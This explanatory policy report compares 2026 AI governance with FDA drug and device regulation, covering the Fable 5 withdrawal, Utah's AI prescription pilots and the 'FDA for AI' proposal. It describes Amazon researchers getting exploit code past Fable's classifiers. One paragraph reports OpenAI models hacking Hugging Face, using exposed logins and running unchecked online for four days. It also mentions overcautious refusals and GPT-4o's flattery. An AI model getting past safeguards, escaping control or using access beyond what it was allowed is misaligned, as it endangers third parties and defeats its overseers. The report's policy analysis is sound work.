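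### The June withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking.

A defender and an attacker may ask the same question about a software flaw, so Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. When attackers are rare, such a filter can block far more legitimate questions than malicious ones. If 100 out of a million security questions came from attackers, a filter that stopped 99 of those and 5% of the legitimate ones would block about 500 legitimate questions for each malicious one. Vetting users avoids much of this overblocking, because Anthropic knows who is asking.

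Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

The two sides give different accounts of the next day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., allowed the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and gave no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led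 the White House to shut down*, 2026).

A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

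Two weeks later the department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

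Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad release around 8 July.

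### Choosing by need and choosing by trust

Medicine has two established ways of giving a risky drug to some people and not others. One is expanded access, which lets patients take an investigational drug outside a trial. Under the FDA's rules, the patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening condition and no satisfactory alternative. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and supplying the drug must not interfere with the trials needed for approval. For a single patient, the doctor must also judge that the drug is probably no more dangerous than the disease. The FDA cannot force the drug company to supply the drug. Nobody has to decide whether the patient is trustworthy, because the patient bears nearly all the risk.

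Restricted distribution applies to approved drugs with a serious known danger, such as thalidomide. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that the manufacturer controlled who received it. Only certified doctors may prescribe it, and certified pharmacies may supply no more than four weeks' worth at a time. Women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests and use contraception. These conditions govern the patient's behaviour because the fetus bears the worst of the risk.

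The American programme for sodium oxybate, a narcolepsy drug, resembles Project Glasswing even more closely. Criminals have used it to drug their victims, so patients can get it only through a specially certified pharmacy that watches for signs of misuse. The concern is "diversion", meaning the drug reaches someone other than the patient. The Commerce Department also used that word to describe its worry about Mythos and Fable.

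Trust is therefore a reasonable test for access to Mythos, since the people most at risk are people other than its users. Need also played some part, because repairs to software that runs banks or power grids protect many people who never use Mythos. But a small hospital, or a volunteer who maintains widely used code, may need the model as much as a bank does and be less likely to appear on a list drawn up by a company and a government. Anthropic has since opened verification programmes for security teams and life scientists, so less well-known groups can apply for access.

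Congress also limited such restrictions on drugs. They must match the specific risk and must not unduly burden patients, especially those in rural areas, and manufacturers may not use them to block generic competitors. Vetted access to AI has no equivalent limits, although early access to a strong model can be a commercial advantage and could be a political one. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) points out that, without public rules, officials could count one party's national committee as a trusted partner and leave out the other's. The think tank frequently criticizes the administration and offers no evidence that this has happened.

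### Compared with a clinical hold

A clinical hold, the FDA's order to delay or suspend a drug study, also lets a government stop a company quickly. Section 312.42 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure.

| | Clinical hold | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A published list, including unreasonable and significant risk, unqualified researchers, and too little information to judge the danger | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; no published test for when a model poses it |
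| Talks beforehand | The FDA tries to resolve the problem first, unless people face immediate and serious risk | Hours of talks, according to officials; a 90-minute deadline, according to Anthropic |
| Explanation | Brief reasons at once, and a written explanation within 30 days | A letter without specific details of the concern |
| Deadline for a reply | The FDA answers a complete response within 30 days | None announced |
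| Way back | The sponsor corrects the problems that the FDA identified | Negotiation, without published criteria |
| Appeal | The sponsor can ask the FDA to reconsider | No dedicated procedure; it is unclear whether Commerce's general appeals process applied |

The June order resembled an FDA hold in its speed and secrecy. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone and send the full explanation up to 30 days later, which is longer than the whole 18-day Anthropic episode. The agency is also often barred from telling the public that a hold exists. But a drug company can read the possible grounds for a hold before it starts a trial, and the FDA must tell it what went wrong and answer its response.

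The government described its concern too broadly for Anthropic to remedy it easily. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had so far given it only verbal evidence. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the government's letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models enabled. The letter also cited a rule about a defined set of countries while restricting nationals of every foreign country.

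The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers it plausible that export law covers a model's weights. But ordinary customers only send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, without ever receiving the weights. Export controls have not traditionally covered this kind of remote use of American software by foreigners. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law was insufficient. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order. The government lifted the controls a week later.

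The order also stopped much more than its apparent cause required. Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards, but the order also cut off the vetted organisations using Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. They lost access for two weeks while they were working to protect their systems. Officials may have included Mythos because of their separate doubts about Glasswing's newer members. If so, they could have removed only those members. By contrast, the FDA can place a partial hold on a study, and it considers whether existing patients would be worse off without the drug.

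Fable was already on general sale, so the emergency power to suspend approved drugs is also relevant. The US health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health. In 1977 the secretary did this to phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The law entitles the manufacturer to an expedited hearing after a suspension, so the government must soon defend its evidence.

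### What is still secret

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the order, who had evaluated it, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked who would decide when to restore access, and on what criteria. A clinical hold's written explanation and reply procedure would have answered roughly these questions.

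Most of the answers are not public. The letter to Anthropic is public because Bloomberg published a copy. When Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos again, he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he also reserved the right to change the licence requirements. On 30 June he cited his department's evaluation of the diversion risks as the reason for lifting the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic has described its own commitments and the new classifier, but outsiders don't know which of these persuaded the department.

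The rules for later models are secret too. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. A developer may therefore be unable to tell in advance whether its next model needs approval.

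### The dispute over acting fast

The government had a serious case for acting quickly. Attackers may use a bypass within hours of learning about it. Nobody can undo the theft of data or the shutdown of a hospital's computers, but a model withdrawn by mistake can be restored. In Rennes and San Francisco, companies carried on before they understood what had gone wrong, and officials might reasonably have wanted to avoid the same error. According to Nolan, the news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. But it was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks.

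Anthropic's main objection was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, switching off Fable did little to stop them. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would.

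Officials were probably worried more about what the bypass might lead to than about what it had already produced. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set. Fable is the same model with safeguards added, so even a small weakness in them could be a sign that attackers might reach the rest of its abilities. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a narrow bypass predicts a broad one, which testers can investigate. Anthropic reports that government researchers later examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This supports the company's position, but it is the company's own account. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

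Critics object to the lack of standards behind the order, even if the order itself was right. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, described the resulting system as "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Suspicion of retaliation is stronger because the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute influenced the June order. The Center for American Progress concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But without published standards, outsiders can't tell a sound security decision from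 retaliation.

Unpublished standards can also make companies less candid. Anthropic had told the government about Fable's release several times beforehand, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials did not object. If a company cannot rely on officials' lack of objection, and a competitor's phone call can reverse it, the company may volunteer less information next time. Drug sponsors share bad news with the FDA partly because the law requires it and partly because they know how the agency may respond.

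Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the security tests classified but publishing a measure of computing power or capability so that developers know whether their model is covered. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a new agency that could examine an urgent claim within 72 hours and impose a temporary order, then publish or file written findings within 30 days. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and courts could review them. The agency might require a repair and monitoring for a narrow bypass, and might limit the model to certain customers for a more serious one.

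This would preserve most of the speed officials wanted. Its weak point is staffing, since Rasser reports that the government's existing AI testing centre has only about 30 people. Those staff would also have to tell a minor bypass from a serious one within three days.

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that could help with this judgement. It scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. But the proposal doesn't specify a score at which a model should be withdrawn, so it is more like a scale for grading side effects in a drug trial than a rule for when to stop the trial.

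### Models that never go on sale

A drug company needs permission before it gives a new drug to even one volunteer, including one of its own employees. AI companies can use a new model internally with far less outside control. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not require permission for that use. The June order restricted Anthropic's foreign employees only because of how export law defines an export.

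An unreleased model can harm people if it can act outside the company that built it, whereas a drug still in the laboratory has no patients to harm. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes disclosures that OpenAI's most powerful models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and operated unchecked on the internet for four days. The models used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reporting has proved insufficient and calls for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

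A company worried about a model's dangers could keep it for internal use only. This would prevent customers from misusing the model, which was the government's main fear about Fable. It would offer less protection against a model escaping its test environment, and the company would lose the outside users who often notice faults first, as they did with GPT-4o. It would also weaken any rule that applies only at release. Drug companies follow the testing rules largely because they need approval to sell, but an AI company can profit from an unreleased model by using it to write code and do research.

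## AI used in medicine: the same rules applied to software that changes

In January 2026, Doctronic began letting people in Utah renew prescriptions through an AI chatbot. The state set aside its rules on who may prescribe and in exchange imposed conditions much like those of a drug trial, including stages, monthly reports and a power to stop the program. But Doctronic can change its software after doctors have checked it, and medicine's usual tests are designed for products that stay the same.

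### What Utah waived, and on what terms

Utah lets only licensed professionals prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can suspend a state rule for one company for up to a year, with possible extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, as long as the company kept to the terms.

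A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the old label or bottle. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. The software can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It covers a list of about 190 drugs. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

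Several of the terms resemble those a drug sponsor works under. Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising without permission, and the Office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Patients must acknowledge that they are dealing with AI, and are told how the company will use their data and where to complain. But the required disclosures leave out the risk of a wrong renewal, whereas a consent form for a drug trial would have to explain a comparable risk. Doctronic must also report any bad health outcome "resulting from a renewal" that it learns about, so it first has to decide whether the renewal was the cause, which a drug researcher doesn't have to do before reporting.

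Utah can't waive federal law, and the FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software that makes treatment decisions. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the waiver, called the principle "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The state oversees the software if it counts as a kind of doctor rather than a device, which would fall to the FDA. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency said it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and has indicated it will mostly leave them alone.

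### How the doctors' review shrinks

Doctors check every renewal at first and fewer later. In autumn 2026, Utah allowed another company, Nolla Health, to go further and issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's stages, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the conditions for moving from one to the next.

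| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Doctors approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, for 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Doctors approve every prescription in advance, for 100 patients |
| Second stage | Doctors review every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Doctors review prescriptions afterwards, for 500 patients |
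| Third stage | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors review a sample |
| To leave the first stage | Benchmarks, with no figures in the agreement, and the Office's approval | Doctors agree with at least 95% of prescriptions, and the software misses no automatic exclusion |

Doctronic originally needed only 250 cases in total to leave the first stage. The state later required 250 in each medication group, which is an improvement because a mixed batch of 250 might have included only a handful of renewals for blood thinners, too few for doctors to learn much about the software's mistakes with them. Even 250 in one group is a small number. By the rule of three, if 250 renewals produce no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

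Nolla's 95% threshold is clearer than anything Doctronic or the AI companies with preview agents have published, but its reliability depends on the number of cases. Software that doctors agree with 93% of the time in the long run would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% in a batch of 100 cases, but less than a 5% chance in a batch of 500.

The third stage is much weaker at finding rare errors. Suppose Doctronic handles 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them are dangerous. A 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every conversation, which would help unless the checker tends to miss the same errors as the system it checks.

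The newer pilots also have a stopping rule. A company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure to the state within 24 hours. The report immediately suspends autonomous prescribing, and doctors go back to approving everything. The researchers in Rennes had no such instruction when a volunteer fell ill. The rule would suit preview agents, because a company could make its agent ask before each action again without taking it away from customers.

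### The first results

The state published five months of first-stage results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors was satisfied in 97% of cases.

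The 97% flatters the software, because the second doctor saw only cases to which the first had objected. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. It is also possible to estimate how much of the disagreement was chance. If each doctor objected to 9% of renewals at random, both would object to the same renewal less than 1% of the time. In fact both objected about 3% of the time, so roughly a third of the first doctors' objections held up, and some renewals probably did have a problem that careful doctors tend to notice. (The second doctor may also have been swayed by knowing about the objection.)

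Utah officials said in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but agreement measures whether a renewal looked right given the information the software had collected. It can't show whether the patient left something out or what happened after they took the pills. The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review.

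About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When its doctors and software disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that a user could exploit. The Office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

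Utah may have trouble getting such evidence from this design. People choose to use Doctronic, and they may be more organised about their medicines than people who don't, so a simple comparison could credit the software with the effects of their good habits. Medical researchers usually solve this problem by assigning people at random. Utah could offer the chatbot to a random half of a group of volunteers and a free video appointment to the other half, then count how many in each half were still taking their medicine six months later.

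### The dispute with the medical board

Alan Smith, the head of Utah's medical licensing board, said he and his colleagues learned about the pilot from the news. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every refill, and added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board could only advise, whereas an ethics committee could have blocked a drug trial it objected to.

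Its members' concerns changed the pilot anyway. Doctronic's list of drugs had included flecainide, one of the two heart-rhythm drugs that caused extra deaths in the 1991 trial of patients who had survived heart attacks. Doctors still prescribe flecainide to some other patients, but must choose those patients carefully. The experts who reviewed the list before launch had removed several risky drugs but not flecainide. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing it, and the Office has since done so. The memorandum also proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days.

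The Office's main defence of the pilot was that ordinary renewals are often careless too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills in batches with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. People who can't get their medicine also come to harm. The Office argued that requiring Doctronic to see each patient's full medical record would hold the AI to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

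This is a fair argument, and it applies to agents more widely, since the alternative to an AI assistant is often a tired person. But the Office itself conceded that the comparison was incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Old records also matter most in chronic illness, because the question is usually whether something has changed. The Office decided to encourage patients to share their records but not to require it.

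Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's earlier evidence was its own scientists' study of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the software's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's about 80% of the time. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe. Bressman's criticism is somewhat weaker because doctors approved every renewal in the first stage, which is a reasonable way to collect the missing data.

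### Who answers for a bad renewal

The waiver doesn't stop an injured patient from suing. But Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office objected in May 2026, about four months after the launch, and proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says companies in its programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

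Anthropic and OpenAI have similar caps in their terms for agents. Utah differed because a public body had a reason to read the terms and the power to insist on changes.

The doctors' position is less clear. The state stresses that every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, so that somebody is accountable. But under the agreement, the licensing division also promised not to discipline a doctor for unprofessional conduct if the doctor's only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, though a patient could still sue. By the third stage, the named doctor will not see most of the renewals.

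Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, argued in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the pilot deserves analysis, not outright dismissal, since many patients struggle to see a doctor just to renew a prescription. But Mello found the contract unclear about who is accountable for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Mello also worried about "scope creep", in which a company gets its software accepted and then changes it substantially with much less scrutiny.

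### A trial of something that won't stay the same

Doctronic has already described such a change. Doctors judged that the software was overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them for medical reasons, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. That could help patients. But the 91% agreement rate comes from the cautious version. A less cautious version would approve more borderline cases, where doctors are more likely to object, so the rate might not hold.

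The agreement allows for regular updates and lets the company use clinical outcomes for further training. It does not appear to require the software to go through full review again when the underlying model changes. The Office could add that requirement, since it can impose new safeguards at any time.

A drug trial can support years of sales because the factory keeps making the same molecule. Suppose 1,250 patients use a piece of software over a year without serious harm, but the company replaces the model every month. If the versions are practically identical, the rule of three gives a plausible rate of serious harm of no more than 0.24%. If they are unrelated, each has been tested on only about 104 people, and the limit for the latest version is 2.9%. The right limit is somewhere between these two, and the company can't know where without testing how the versions differ.

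Some medical products also change. Manufacturers alter the flu vaccine most years to match the strains in circulation, and regulators don't demand a new trial with thousands of people each time, because the manufacturing process stays the same and they understand what the new strain changes. But engineers can seldom predict everything a new language model will do differently. For example, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's behavior more than OpenAI expected.

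### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices whose AI changes. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes before making them. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later.

A company that makes software to look for bleeding on brain scans would use the first part of the plan to list the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on more scans or accepting images from another brand of scanner. In the second part, it would explain how it will collect the data and retrain and test the model, what score a new version must reach, and how it will release the update and tell users. In the third, it would assess the risks and benefits of each change and of the changes combined.

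If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as each one passes the agreed tests. It must not release a version that fails. Under the ordinary rules, a change outside the plan needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly alters what the device is for. For example, the company would normally need a new review to let the software diagnose tumours as well, or read scans without a radiologist.

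With the plan, a company debates an update before it has a finished product waiting to launch. OpenAI had to weigh its testers' doubts about GPT-4o against good A/B results it already had. A company with a plan would have agreed beforehand which results counted.

It might still have missed that fault, because none of OpenAI's launch tests measured flattery, and a plan commits a company only to the tests someone thought to include.

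### Could such a plan cover a general-purpose agent?

The FDA's approach to planned changes probably wouldn't work for AI agents. A plan has to keep the device within its intended use, and an agent sold for "everyday tasks" has hardly any limits on its use. The FDA also expects a short list of specific changes that the company can test, but a new underlying model may alter thousands of behaviours at once. Some agent developers rent their model from another company, which can retire it before they are ready. Fixed tests also become outdated. By August 2026, Anthropic's newer models were blocking every attack in the test the company had used for its browser pilot a year earlier.

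A plan for an agent might work better if it described what the agent is allowed to do and left the internal workings to the company. For an email agent, the company could commit itself to releasing a new model only if the model passed three checks:

- Outside testers, using new attacks each time, succeed less often than an agreed limit.
- In thousands of runs on dummy accounts, the agent permanently deletes wanted messages no more often than the current version.
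- The first 1% of users to get the update go a set period without a rise in serious complaints.

The plan would not cover new powers, so letting the agent spend money or act without asking would need a new review even if the model had not changed. Under this rule, Anthropic could have kept improving the model in its browser agent, but would have needed a review before making the agent approve its own actions by default.

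Someone outside the company would still have to accept the plan and check that the company followed it. A device maker keeps to its plan because selling an unapproved version is illegal, but most agent developers face no such penalty. Regulators would also have to decide whether to review the model or each product built on it, a central problem for proposals to approve AI the way the FDA approves drugs.

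### Cleared devices with little evidence behind them

The FDA's record with medical AI also shows that a review system can grow without producing much evidence about patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 devices, or 2.5%, were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from a planned start. Twelve had posted results, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

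The search may have missed some trials, for example if a device was studied under one name and sold under another. But even if Lunde overlooked nine outcome studies for every one found, about 98% of the devices would still have none. Not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. Software that sharpens blurred images, for example, could reasonably be judged on the quality of its images.

Lunde blames weak financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials across several hospitals, and the way most devices reach the market. A company usually doesn't have to show that a moderate-risk device improves anyone's health. It can apply for clearance by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same purpose, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make it less safe or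 effective. For AI that reads scans, a company can often show this by running the software on stored images and comparing its answers with experts' answers.

This is cheap and quick, and it makes sense when the predicate is well understood. But the predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and so on back to one that nobody tested on outcomes either. Small losses can also build up along the chain. Suppose each new device is allowed to miss up to two more cases per hundred than its predicate, because a study of practical size can't rule out a smaller difference. After five generations, the newest device could miss ten more cases per hundred than the original, even though every device passed its comparison.

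Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of benefit, as a regular heartbeat was in the 1991 trial. Software may find more tumours without saving lives if the extra tumours would never have caused harm or if doctors were already treating the dangerous ones.

A regulator could easily repeat this pattern with agents by certifying each new browser agent because it resembled last year's. If nobody had measured how often last year's agent deleted files or leaked data, the certificate would mean very little and might mislead customers who assumed somebody had checked. The public would learn more from a voluntary preview with published rates of harm.

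### Phases and licences for medical AI

Hospitals can gather better evidence without waiting for the FDA to ask for it. *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment of artificial intelligence applications* (You et al., 2025) proposes that hospitals introduce AI in four phases modelled on drug trials. In the first, which covers safety, the hospital runs the software on past records or in "silent mode", where doctors don't see its predictions about real patients. The second phase tests whether the software works under favourable conditions, with few staff involved. In the third, the hospital uses it more widely and compares it with existing care, and in the fourth, it keeps monitoring the software for declining performance.

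Silent mode is probably the most useful idea here for agents. Drugs have no equivalent, because nobody can learn what a pill would do without giving it to someone. But an email agent could spend a month drafting replies and proposing deletions without carrying them out, while the company compares them with what the user did. This would use computing power and reveal few consequences of the agent's actions, since nobody would receive the emails, but it could catch many wrong deletions before anyone lost a file. The company could also do this for each major update, running the new version silently while the old one kept working.

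The fourth phase matters more for software than for a drug, because the hospitals that use the software change. A model may get worse when doctors start ordering a new blood test or when a different group of patients arrives, even if the company never changes the code.

Other proposals treat medical AI more like a doctor. Utah's officials have asked the medical board to help evaluate several long-term approaches to regulation. In one, the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would monitor the system through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would keep the power to discipline it. Another relies on structured trials, and a third on oversight throughout the system's life. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Bressman also favours licensing, and compares the situation today with American medicine in the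 early twentieth century, before medical schools and boards agreed on national standards.

A residency is a sensible way to give an agent more independence as it proves itself, and the Utah pilots already work roughly this way. An examination is a less convincing test of an agent's competence. Examiners can ask a young doctor a few hundred questions and infer a great deal about what else the doctor knows, because people who can answer hard questions about kidney disease rarely fail at simple ones. Language models sometimes answer the hard questions and fail at the simple ones. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, so thousands of patients could get the same wrong answer on the same day, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. And a licensed doctor doesn't change overnight, but a company can replace its model, so a licence for software would need to lapse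 when that happens, or at least return the system to supervised practice.

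## The proposal to approve AI models as drugs are approved

Utah is working out how to license AI for one kind of medical work. A much broader proposal, often called an "FDA for AI", would require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing any of the most capable AI models, whatever people use them for. A senior White House official appeared to endorse the proposal in May 2026, but less than a month later the president signed an order that ruled it out.

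### From a Senate hearing to an unpublished framework

The comparison dates back to at least 2016, when Andrew Tutt proposed an FDA for algorithms. It reached Congress in 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Carpenter and Ezell quote his testimony as an example of the proposals they examine. The Ada Lovelace Institute published its plan for an approval gate later in 2023, and libertarian writers quickly opposed the idea.

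The White House took up the comparison after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos. On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which new models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). He was talking about AI that might "create vulnerabilities", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026), so the proposal was narrower than an approval system for every advanced model.

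Even so, the technology industry and other parts of the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, publicly promised to back innovators over bureaucracy. Tech Policy Press reported that President Trump then cancelled the signing of a draft order an hour before it was due to take place because the order might slow innovation. Yet the draft was voluntary for AI companies, and its one mandatory provision required the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

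*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on 2 June, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from a new or existing statute.

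Ten days later the government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took this as proof that the voluntary programme had been an involuntary approval system from the start. In July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, still insisted there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

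Officials showed the finished framework to selected companies in August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

Approval regulation has two parts, required tests and a veto. On paper, the American system in late 2026 has neither. The government has shown that it can stop a release in practice, but it has not published what evidence a company must produce to prevent that. Supporters of an FDA for AI wanted the veto mainly as a way to get such evidence.

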